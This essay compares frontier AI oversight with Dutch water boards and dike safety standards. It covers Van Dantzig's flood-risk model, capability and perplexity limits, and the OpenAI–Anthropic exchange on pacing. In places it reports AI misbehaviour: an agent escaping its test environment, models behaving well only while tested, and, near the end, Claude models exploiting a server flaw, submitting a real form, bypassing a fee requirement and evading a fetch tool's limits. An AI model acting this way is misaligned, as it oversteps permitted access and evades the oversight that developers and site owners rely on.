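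President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. The December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so these laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

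There is a good case for one federal rule. A Dutch board's borders follow the water, but a model that is dangerous in California is equally dangerous in Texas, and writing the same report in fifty formats doesn't make a developer's models safer. If Congress passed a strong federal law, state laws on the same subject would add little.

In 2009 the Dutch provinces proposed to do the boards' work themselves. A ban on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them would be more like dissolving the boards and appointing nobody to watch the dikes, which even the revolutionaries of 1795 avoided. State oversight may be inefficient, but for now state laws impose duties on frontier developers that no federal law does.

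In October 2026, Trump announced another federal body, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. It may bring more expertise into the government, but because it was created by announcement, Trump or the next president can end it the same way.

### Brussels and the national authorities

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with those models, such as software that screens job applicants. If a developer builds a product on its own model, the AI Office can supervise that product too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving the office exclusive power over more of these cases.

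Having one office oversee the models makes sense for the same reason that the boards share STOWA, their research foundation. A national authority is better placed to visit a hospital and see how doctors use an AI system. This division is weakest when a harm involves both levels, for instance when a hospital's system fails because of a flaw in the underlying model. Each authority then has only part of the evidence and needs the other's help to understand the whole failure.

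The European AI Office has a much weaker footing than a water board. The Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024, inside one of its departments, and pays for it mostly from the EU budget. The Commission also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. If that aim conflicts with a tough inspection, officials can settle the matter within the Commission, and outsiders may never hear of it.

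Britain's institute sits in the ministry that promotes the AI industry, and the American centre sits in the Department of Commerce. Neither has its own law guaranteeing its existence. The argument for functional government applies to both, and it seems stronger for them than for sewage, because a safeguard against an AI disaster, like a dike, can be neglected for years before anyone notices.

### An AI authority before a disaster

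A single-purpose AI authority would lack most of what protected the Dutch boards. Farmers needed their ditches drained every winter, so they had a reason to defend the boards even in decades without a flood. An AI overseer would provide no service that people would miss within weeks. It would also lack centuries of practice and political party members who had served on its board. The best-organised group with an interest in it would be the developers, who might defend it for the wrong reasons.

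An institution that oversees frontier AI could gain a legal basis and an income early, as Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority did. The authority licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. Parliament created it by an act of 1990, twelve years after the first birth through in vitro fertilisation, and no disaster had forced the decision. Fees from clinics pay most of its costs. In 2010 the government planned to abolish it and give its work to larger health regulators, but dropped the plan in 2013 after a consultation.

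The authority had unusual support from scientists. In the mid-1980s many members of Parliament wanted to ban embryo research, so scientists campaigned for strict regulation instead. Without the credible threat of a ban, they might have opposed regulation. Also, no foreign rival's progress seemed to threaten national security, a threat that American politicians now cite to argue against limits on AI.

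An institution's own income and a law may not be enough to protect it either. After the financial crisis, the United States created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, instead of asking Congress every year. In 2025 the acting director Trump had chosen declined to request the next payment, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. In a water board, members elected by residents set the tax, and a minister cannot stop its collection by installing a new chair.

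American developers may already face something like the scientists' choice. They dislike having to follow different state laws, so Congress could offer to replace the state laws on frontier models with one federal law, provided that the same law created an authority with a fixed task, a right of entry and a fee that developers had to pay. The president should not be able to replace the authority's leaders at will, although recent court decisions make that hard to guarantee.

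If Congress overrode the state laws first and promised the authority for later, much as the Dutch constitution of 1848 promised a law, developers would have what they wanted and little reason to support the rest.

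## How the Dutch decide how safe a dike must be

An authority with a fixed task needs to know when it has done enough. For dikes, Dutch law sets a safety standard, which is the yearly probability of flooding or dike failure that it accepts for a stretch of dike. A dike that meets its standard can still fail. If the standard is 1 in 3,000, someone who lives for 75 years behind a dike that only just meets it has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing it fail.

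### Setting, meeting and checking the standard

Parliament first wrote dike standards into law in 1996 and replaced them in 2017. Since 2024 the numerical standards have been in a government decree under a broader environmental act. The water boards and Rijkswaterstaat must make their dikes meet the standards, and the boards and the state fund the work. Every twelve years they assess each stretch using a method the minister prescribes, and a national inspectorate reviews the results.

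Separating these jobs matters because a board that set its own standard could lower it to avoid an unpopular tax rise. The boards still assess their own dikes, which is a weakness. The prescribed method reduces this problem because two engineers who use it on the same dike should get similar results.

### Van Dantzig's calculation

Until the 1930s, engineers built a dike to withstand the highest flood anyone had recorded there. In 1939 the engineer P.J. Wemelsfelder plotted fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam. He found that tides became rarer by the same factor with each extra centimetre of height, with no sign of a maximum. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956) recounts that a government committee agreed a year later that storm surges have no practical upper limit. No dike is therefore completely safe, and somebody has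 to decide how much risk to accept.

David van Dantzig was a mathematician at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, which advised the Delta Commission, the government's committee on flood protection after 1953. He received the question in October 1953, and the centre had a provisional answer by December. He treated it as an insurance problem:

1. Raising a dike by X metres costs kX, plus a starting cost that is the same for any height.
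2. The yearly probability of a flood falls to p₀·exp(−aX). Here p₀ is the present probability, and a measures how quickly extra height makes floods rarer.
3. A flood destroys everything in the polder, worth V, so the expected loss each year is V·p₀·exp(−aX).
4. A fund that earns interest at a rate d and covers all expected future losses must hold V·p₀·exp(−aX)/d.
5. The best height makes the cost of the dike plus the fund as small as possible. At that height, the last centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves.

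Solving for X gives

X* = (1/a) · ln(a·p₀·V / (d·k))

Suppose a dike now has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year and protects property worth €20 billion. Each metre of added height costs €100 million, the discount rate is 2 percent, and a is 3 per metre, so every 23 centimetres added halves the probability of failure. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 300, and the best increase in height is 1.9 metres.

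| Raise the dike by | Yearly flood probability | Cost of the dike (€ million) | Fund for future losses (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 m | 1 in 2,000 | 100 | 498 | 598 |
| 1.5 m | 1 in 9,000 | 150 | 111 | 261 |
| 1.9 m | 1 in 30,000 | 190 | 33 | 223 |
| 2.5 m | 1 in 181,000 | 250 | 6 | 256 |
| 3 m | 1 in 810,000 | 300 | 1 | 301 |

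Building a dike too low costs more than building it too high. A dike half a metre below the best height costs about €66 million more in total, while one half a metre above it costs €24 million more. The best probability, d·k/(a·V), does not depend on p₀, so the condition of the old dike affects how much work is needed but not how safe the new one should be.

### The inputs nobody knew

Van Dantzig had only rough values for most of his inputs, and adding economic growth and the slow sinking of the dikes to the model made it harder to fill in. He therefore used the most cautious reasonable value for each input. He set a at 2.6 and p₀ at 0.0038, and assumed 10 billion guilders of property and a cost of 42 million guilders for each metre a dike was raised. He also doubled the value of the property to allow for losses that have no market price. On these assumptions, a dike that could hold back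 a sea level of 4.25 metres should be raised to hold back 6.73 metres. He thought this too pessimistic and regarded about 6 metres as safe enough.

Human lives were the hardest loss to include. The 1953 flood killed about 1,800 people and did 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage, so doubling the property value to account for the deaths would value each life at roughly a million guilders. Van Dantzig thought this was far more than the state could apply as a norm elsewhere. But a sum it could apply everywhere would hardly have changed the dikes, because the formula uses the logarithm of V, the value at risk. He thought it made no sense to add one centimetre to a dike on account of human lives.

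So he proposed multiplying V by a factor for lives and for the advantage of being in control of events. He wanted the responsible authorities to choose the factor, because science could not. He admitted that part of their decision "already hides itself behind the selection of these constants". The same is true of any official risk figure, since whoever picks the cautious values is already making policy.

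### From water levels to floods

The Delta Commission's standard for central Holland, the area around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, was 1 in 10,000 a year. Along the upper Rhine and Meuse, where a flood would do less damage, the later standard was 1 in 1,250. These figures gave the probability of a water level the dike had to withstand, not the probability of a flood. On Van Dantzig's line for Hook of Holland, the 1 in 10,000 water level is about 5 metres.

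A dike can fail before the water reaches the level it was designed for, for instance if the river hollows out the sand beneath it. TU Delft's teaching page *Economic Optimization Example* cites a 2014 national study that found flood probabilities on the order of 1 in 100 a year. This was one reason the standards changed in 2017 to cover the probability of flooding itself.

Economists also corrected Van Dantzig's treatment of growth. His formula restores the same flood probability after every round of works, and Eijgenraam (2006) noted in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* that it was still in use half a century later. But a polder that grows richer has more to lose. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam says the expected yearly loss should stay within a constant range, so the flood probability has to fall as wealth rises. In the example,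 the expected loss at the best height is about €670,000 a year. If the property doubles in value, keeping the loss at that level requires lowering the flood probability to 1 in 60,000 by raising the dike another 23 centimetres. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* builds on this work with a model in which the best plan is to raise the dike at regular intervals.

### Basic protection for each person

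Cost-benefit analysis alone would leave a thinly populated polder with a weak dike, because there is little property to save. The 2017 law therefore added a minimum called basic protection, which says that nobody living behind a primary dike should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

How often a dike may fail depends on how deadly a flood would be. If a breach would kill one in a hundred of the people present and nobody could leave in time, the dike may fail at most once in 1,000 years on average. If half of them could leave, it may fail once in 500 years. Where a flood would kill many people at once or do great economic damage, the standard is stricter than basic protection requires. The standards run from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year, with 1 in a million for a stretch beside the Borssele nuclear power plant.

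The Netherlands aims to give everyone behind the dikes basic protection by 2050, according to Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026). The joint strengthening programme expects to work on about 2,000 of the roughly 3,450 kilometres of primary defences by then, so more than half of the system already falls short or will without work. The boards plan to invest €1.23 billion a year in flood defences until 2030. If they continued at that rate, they would spend about €30 billion by 2050. This is only a rough guide to the cost, because it ignores rising prices and includes some lesser dikes.

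A standard that many dikes fail is still useful, even with a seemingly lenient deadline 33 years after the law, because the boards can use it to decide which stretches to repair first. The goal may also be hard to maintain. The programme's partners review its course every six years, and in the second review they concluded that they could not continue on the present course (Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Herijking Deltaprogramma* (2026)). They want to reserve space along all the large waters for future dikes.

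### Changing the inputs

Van Dantzig's method gave useful answers even though he had only rough estimates of most of its inputs. To be useful for frontier AI, it would have to work when much less is known. Changing one input of the worked example at a time shows which gaps in knowledge matter.

| Changed input | Best height | Flood probability at that height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 m | 1 in 30,000 |
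| Present probability (p₀) 100 times lower | 0.4 m | 1 in 30,000 |
| Property (V) worth 100 times more | 3.4 m | 1 in 3 million |
| Discount rate (d) of 1 percent | 2.1 m | 1 in 60,000 |
| a = 1 per metre | 4.6 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| a = 0.1 per metre | 23 m | 1 in 1,000 |
| a = 0.01 per metre | 0 m | 1 in 100 |

A hundredfold error in p₀, the present flood probability, changes the best height by only about 1.5 metres. But engineers who put p₀ at 1 in 10,000 when it was 1 in 100 would add just 37 centimetres and leave people with a flood probability of 1 in 300. They can guard against this cheaply by assuming the worse figure, since the extra 1.5 metres costs about €150 million and the dike protects €20 billion.

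An error in *a*, the measure of how much good each metre of dike does, has no such remedy. If *a* is lower than the engineers believe, they should build much higher, unless it is below some value, in which case they should not build at all. People who don't know *a* can't tell which of these to do.

With AI, people disagree greatly about p₀, the chance of a catastrophe if developers do nothing more. The logarithm could remove much of the effect of that disagreement on the result. But a would be the reduction in that chance from another month of testing or another million euros spent on safeguards, and nobody knows how large that reduction is. There are no records of past AI catastrophes comparable to the tide tables.

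Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. This is evidence that work on safeguards improves protection. It does not give a probability that safeguards will fail, because a determined attacker may have weeks or, unlike the sea, may seek out a less protected model.

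The value of V is also a problem. If the loss is human extinction, some people would call it infinite, and the formula then gives infinitely high dikes. Van Dantzig faced a version of this problem. He sketched a curve on which losses jump once a country can no longer reclaim its flooded land and level off where national existence becomes impossible, but he could not put a number on either point.

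### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Nuclear regulators set numerical limits without a formula like Van Dantzig's. According to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American operators must show that the probability per reactor-year is below 1 in 10,000 for severe core damage and below 1 in a million for a large radioactive release. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

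If each of the 94 reactors in the United States had a yearly core damage probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, one core would be damaged about every 106 years on average. That is too rare for anyone to check the probability by waiting, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which break often enough to count.

Aviation regulators use the same approach. A failure that would destroy an airliner must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. To set this limit, regulators started from the observed accident rate of the time, roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. They then divided that tenth among a hundred possible failures, a number they guessed.

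Behrens and Özcan draw their lesson from how responsibility for safety is divided. In nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies have to show that they meet it, and inspectors check. The Dutch divide these three jobs for dikes too, but AI companies mostly do all three themselves, setting their own limits and judging whether they have met them.

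AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) objects that nuclear technology changes too slowly to be a good model, and recommends learning from finance, where risks change within seconds, and from cybersecurity, which has adversaries. The objection is a strong one against copying the calculations, since a failure rate measured on one AI model may not hold for the next. But it gives much less reason to reject the division of roles, because a company whose technology changes quickly has at least as much reason as a slower one to set itself an easy limit.

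### Capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds

A risk threshold for AI would set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, think such limits are better founded than the alternatives, but that the risks are too hard to estimate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards once a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

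Evaluators can test for such an ability today, which is a great advantage. But the threshold does not specify how good the safeguards must be. It is like a rule that specifies which polders need a dike but not how high the dike must be.

Legislators have preferred to count computing power, as in the EU's presumption for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such rules assume progress comes from larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies had begun to improve models through "reasoning" instead, by letting them work on a problem for longer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that reasoning training turns computing power into ability at a different rate from pretraining. Two models just below the same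 limit may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly text surprises a model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the evaluator records the probability q that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln q)

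A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity is better, and people in the field often use its logarithm, called the loss.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If those are natural logarithms, a model at that level is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

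A dike standard regulates the defence because the Dutch cannot control the sea, but Pachocki would regulate the hazard itself, which developers do control. This makes sense when nobody knows the value of a, since a company can stop short of a danger even if it can't calculate how much protection it would need against that danger.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure on 30 November. They wrote that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where to set that limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI said it had already paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September,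 after an agent escaped its test environment.

### Whether perplexity measures the right thing

Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that companies split text into tokens differently, which skews comparisons of loss per token. Suppose two models give a sentence the same probability, with a total loss of 9. One divides the sentence into 12 tokens and has a loss of 0.75 per token, while the other uses 15 and has 0.60. If loss per token may not fall below 0.70, only the second model breaks the limit. Davidmanheim expects this to make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. The problem seems fairly easy to fix, since an outside body could test every model on the same text and measure loss per character.

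Perplexity also rewards confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that it does not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose one model answers ten yes-or-no questions correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 60 percent each time. Its perplexity is 1.67. Another model gives the right answer 99 percent on nine questions but only 10 percent on the tenth, which it gets wrong. Its perplexity is lower, at 1.27, so it looks better.

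The larger gap is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then improve a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems or behaving well. OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Users would not have called the two models similar. But the scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrain more now than it would have in 2024.

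Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the estimate will apply to them directly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

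### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The first is the gap after pretraining. His figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

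Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be very capable. They think auditors who could read the training methods and data would catch crude tricks, but that the line between a trick and a genuine change of method may be unclear.

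His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections, because the limit could then make the remaining progress more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

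Larsen and his colleagues share that worry. Discoveries that companies were banned from using would pile up, and a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the discoveries, could catch up very quickly. They still favour the proposal, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. Time gained is worth something even if progress later speeds up, and companies could amend a first standard. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance.

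Dutch experience supports their case for starting with an imperfect measure. For more than half a century the country judged its dikes by a water level, which covered only some of the causes of dike failure, and still built much better dikes than it had in 1953. It also supports Kaplan, because the water-level measure left weak dikes undetected until engineers estimated the probability of flooding directly. The Dutch could replace the measure because Parliament controlled it. A standard that exists only as an agreement between rivals would be harder to change, since each would favor the version that slowed it down least.

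Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring comes closest to the Dutch standard of 2017, because it concerns whether the protection would fail. It may also be the hardest to measure. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when people are testing them, and a model that notices can behave well until the test ends.

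## What depends on a hazard people can see

A common explanation for why the Dutch have paid their water boards for so long is that they can see the water from the top of the dike. If so, AI oversight is in trouble, because its hazards are mostly out of sight. But the explanation runs together four properties of floods:

- Visible: people can see the danger without an expert's help.
- Local: the harm falls on the people who decide about the protection and pay for it.
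- Recurrent: similar events happen often enough for people to remember and count them.
- Survivable: a failure leaves enough people, money and government to repair the damage and learn from it.

A hazard can have some of these properties and lack others. Peat soil sinks by roughly a centimetre a year. The sinking is local and never stops, but nobody sees it happen. A sea flood is impossible to miss, but it may hit any one village only once in two centuries. The final report of the Deltacommissie (Delta Commission) counts more than a hundred storm flood disasters since about 1200, or one every six years for the country as a whole. The floods between 1877 and 1916 mostly hit the same area, and then the country had no serious storm flood for 37 years.

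### The night of 31 January 1953

On 31 January 1953 a storm coincided with a spring tide in the North Sea. By about five in the afternoon the water at Kruiningen in Zeeland stood 3.66 metres above sea level and the ferries had stopped, according to the Watersnoodmuseum, the flood museum. People in Zeeland were not very worried. They expected something like the flooding that German and Allied forces had caused in parts of the province during the war, and the authorities told them there was no reason to panic.

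The national broadcaster had received messages from Scotland about millions of falling trees, but it went off the air that night to observe the Sunday rest. Havekes and van Dam add that people in the region were used to storm surges and struggled to tell whether this one was dangerous. Their experience of small floods probably made them slower to recognise that this one was large.

At Hook of Holland the water reached 3.85 metres, more than half a metre above the previous record. The dikes broke during the night and 1,836 people died. The Deltacommissie counted some 90 gaps through which the tide ran in and out and another 500 or so breaches, far more than the usual figure of about 150. The storm damaged nearly half of the thousand kilometres of dike in the south-west, and more than 72,000 people had to leave their homes.

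The flood could have been far worse. A dike on the Hollandse IJssel, a river near Rotterdam, began to give way. It protected more than a million people on the lowest land in the country. According to Canon van Nederland's *The great flood*, someone steered a ship into the breach, and the dike held. The commission later calculated that the sea at Hook of Holland could have risen about three-quarters of a metre higher if the strongest wind had coincided with that season's highest tide.

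### What officials already knew

Johan van Veen, an engineer at Rijkswaterstaat, had been warning about the sea dikes since the 1930s. He had a reputation there as a "difficult" official, according to Design Museum's *Ominous advice regarding closing off Zeeland*, and became known as Dr. Cassandra, after the prophetess nobody believed.

In April 1939 the minister set up a committee on storm floods, with Van Veen as its secretary. Its members estimated that by 2000 the sea would have about a 20 percent chance per century of reaching 4 to 4.05 metres at Hook of Holland, or roughly 1 in 450 per year. They had thus told the ministry to plan for a higher sea than the one that broke the dikes in 1953. They had also concluded that long stretches of dike needed raising unless engineers dammed some of the inlets.

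The authorities acted on these figures in a few places. From 1940, builders used them for new dikes on the mainland of Noord-Brabant. In 1950 engineers dammed the Brielse Maas, a river arm near Rotterdam, and after the flood the minister said this had undoubtedly spared the neighbouring islands from worse. Elsewhere, repairing war damage came first. According to a 2003 article quoted by the Watersnoodmuseum, the weak spots were "practically marked on the map". In November 1952 the minister ordered a study of damming the largest inlets, and Van Veen presented a rough plan to his superiors two days before the flood.

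Ignoring the warning was not plainly foolish, because a 1 in 450 yearly chance adds up to only about 3 percent over the fourteen years from 1939 to 1953. The chance of a flood was higher, since many dikes could not hold back a sea that high. Still, each year a government with bombed towns to rebuild could defend postponing work on the dikes for one more year.

### Reform within weeks

The minister appointed the Delta Commission on 18 February 1953, and it met three days later. By late May it had recommended two urgent works, raising a dike on the island of Schouwen and closing off the Hollandse IJssel. Within about a year of the flood it proposed damming the sea inlets. Havekes and van Dam attribute much of this speed to the many reports that already existed. The minister told the members that they could build on more than fifteen years of work by Rijkswaterstaat.

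*How High is High Enough?* (Kruizinga and Lewis, 2018) reconstructs the commission's discussions from its papers. The chairman, August Maris, thought he had little time. He told the members that vivid memories of the flood would fade, and that taxpayers might then become less willing to pay. By 1954 the members were deadlocked over how to calculate the right height for the dikes, but they agreed to leave their doubts about method out of the reports and to sign unanimously.

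The commission chose defences that could withstand a sea level of about 5 metres. Van Dantzig and his colleague Koos Kriens argued for 6 to 6.5 metres in a minority report, which the commission kept out of its interim reports. One member, Pierre de Blocq van Kuffeler, thought that if the commission asked for 7.5 metres, nobody would build anything, because the Dutch were not convinced they needed defences that high.

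Kruizinga and Lewis's criticism applies to the interim reports, on which the government based the Delta Act. The final report, published after the act had passed and the money was secure, is much more open about uncertainty. It states that many other curves would fit the tide records about as well as the one the members chose. The late disclosure probably got the dams built sooner, but it meant that Parliament voted without knowing how uncertain the numbers were.

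### Whether a visible sea sustains the boards

The best evidence that memory of a disaster keeps people interested in their water board comes from the 2008 elections. Average turnout was under 23 percent. Zeeland, which the 1953 flood had hit hardest, was the only province where turnout exceeded 30 percent, though about two-thirds of its voters still stayed at home. Most of them had probably been born since the flood, so the memory may have passed from parents to children. However, one election cannot show whether people in Zeeland voted more often because of that memory or only because they live on islands and peninsulas with tidal water on several sides.

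The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the 1940s, when officials beside the same sea did not strengthen dikes known to be weak. Seeing the sea gives people a reason to want a dike, but it does not tell them whether the dike is high enough. That depends on how high the sea might one day reach, and estimating this took decades of tide readings and a statistical method.

Surveys suggest that most Dutch people worry little about floods. The economists Wouter Botzen, Jeroen Aerts and Jeroen van den Bergh surveyed about 1,000 homeowners and reported in 2009 that they generally thought the risk was low. Those near the main rivers or on low ground thought it was higher, which roughly matched the real differences in risk. But people on land that no dike protects tended to underestimate their risk. Teun Terpstra surveyed 1,071 residents of two coastal communities and one on a river, and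 reported in 2011 that people with more trust in the public flood defences thought a flood less likely, dreaded it less and were less inclined to prepare for one.

The OECD's 2014 review, based on interviews and documents, similarly described an "awareness gap" among Dutch citizens, who took their safety for granted and knew little about who provided it.

If most residents are unworried, the yearly funding for the dikes cannot depend on fear. Water boards collect their tax after quiet winters as well as stormy ones. A visible disaster seems to matter most when a country creates or reforms an institution, while the tax and the law sustain it afterwards. This is encouraging for AI oversight, because a parliament can copy a tax and a legal duty even when it cannot make the danger visible.

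### Building behind good dikes

Good protection can also make the next disaster larger. The American geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defences encourage people to build on land that floods, which later writers called the levee effect.

Suppose a dike has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year and protects property worth €1 billion. The expected loss is €10 million a year. A better dike lowers the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the expected loss to €1 million. If the safer land then attracts another €4 billion of houses and offices, the expected loss rises to €5 million. The better dike is still worth having, but it has halved the expected loss instead of cutting it by the 90% its designers promised, and a flood would now cost €5 billion instead of €1 billion.

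The Dutch keep building on low ground. The Zuidplaspolder, north-east of Rotterdam, is among the lowest places in the country, and a municipality is planning a village of about 8,000 homes there, called Cortelande. Its residents will have some of the best flood defences in the world, and most will probably never think about them.

AI could produce the same effect faster. After a few years without a serious accident, banks, hospitals and power companies would have good reason to let AI systems do more. A failure that would have been a nuisance in the first year could then stop payments or surgery. An overseer that counted only accidents would see a good record while this dependence grew.

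### The rivers in 1995 and Limburg in 2021

In late January 1995 the Rhine and the Meuse rose so high that the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people from the polders along the rivers. The main dikes held, and people went home within days.

Plans to strengthen the river dikes had existed for decades, but residents and conservationists had resisted them because engineers wanted to demolish old houses and straighten winding dikes. In 1993 a government commission had proposed gentler designs. A few months after the evacuation, Parliament passed an emergency law that shortened the procedures, and the boards finished most of the work by about 2000. The government then spent some €2.3 billion on Room for the River, a programme that moved dikes back and lowered flood plains at more than thirty places.

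This is a hopeful precedent, because the work started without a deadly flood. But the near miss was hard to ignore, since a quarter of a million people had left their homes and everyone else had watched them on television. As in 1953, the engineers also had a plan ready.

In July 2021 extreme rain flooded the Geul valley in Limburg, in the hilly far south of the Netherlands, including the centre of Valkenburg. The same weather killed more than 180 people in Germany and about 40 in Belgium, but nobody drowned in the Netherlands. The government and the regional authorities set up an advisory panel, which recommended that regions across the country test how they would cope with such rain. The response was slower and vaguer than in 1995, probably because the water came down small streams and steep streets. There was no single line of dikes to raise and no finished design that needed only funding.

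The national review of water plans every six years is meant to prompt action without waiting for a disaster. But when Co Verdaas handed over the latest one in September 2026, after a summer of severe drought, he said that the season's extremes had again brought the country face to face with the facts, according to the Deltaprogramma. A fixed timetable guarantees that somebody will write the report, but a recent shock still makes it easier to get ministers to read it.

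### Water boards abroad

If a visible hazard were enough, Dutch-style boards should do well wherever people can see their water problem. Experience abroad suggests otherwise.

In Fayoum, a farming region south-west of Cairo, Dutch aid helped farmers and residents set up water boards along branch canals from the 1990s. Their problem was mostly shortage. Farmers at the end of a canal get too little water when those upstream take too much, and both groups can see this local problem every season. Farmers could meet and complain through the boards, but for years Egyptian law did not give the boards the right to charge their own fees, as Dutch boards can, and the ministry's engineers kept control of the main supply.

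The Indonesian city of Semarang had a similar experience. With help from Schieland en de Krimpenerwaard, a water board near Rotterdam, it created a polder board for Banger, a district that sinks several centimetres a year and floods at high tide. Although residents see the hazard often, the board could not raise a tax as Dutch water boards do and depended on the city for money.

Havekes and van Dam report that countries around the world are handing water management to local bodies that often have too few legal powers and too little money, much like the small Dutch boards of 1953. The failures abroad also have other causes, such as central governments reluctant to share control, so the two cases are weak evidence about the effect of money alone. Still, they make it hard to argue that water management succeeds mainly because people can see the water.

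### Which properties AI hazards have

The table compares five hazards on the four properties. The ratings for AI are rough because two of the hazards have not yet led to a disaster.

| Hazard | Visible in advance | Local | Recurrent | Survivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | the sea is, a weak dike often is not | yes | yes, over centuries | yes |
| Sinking peat | hardly | yes | never stops | yes |
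| AI agent acting online without permission | only in the developer's records | no | yes | yes, so far |
| Biological weapon made with AI help | no | no | no known disaster | uncertain |
| Loss of control over a powerful system | perhaps not | no | no known disaster | perhaps not |

The last column matters most. The Dutch could use Van Veen's plans after 1953 because the flood covered only part of the country. The rest still had a government, a tax office and engineers, and neighbouring provinces could send boats. A bad enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to carry out such plans. There could also be less time to respond. A storm takes a day to cross the North Sea, but a system that copied itself to other computers could spread while its developer's staff were asleep.

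The third row is the most useful for learning, provided somebody notices the incidents. Agents often act without permission, and so far people have easily survived the consequences.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour in its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a webpage-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the cases much less severe than the break-ins it reported earlier that year.

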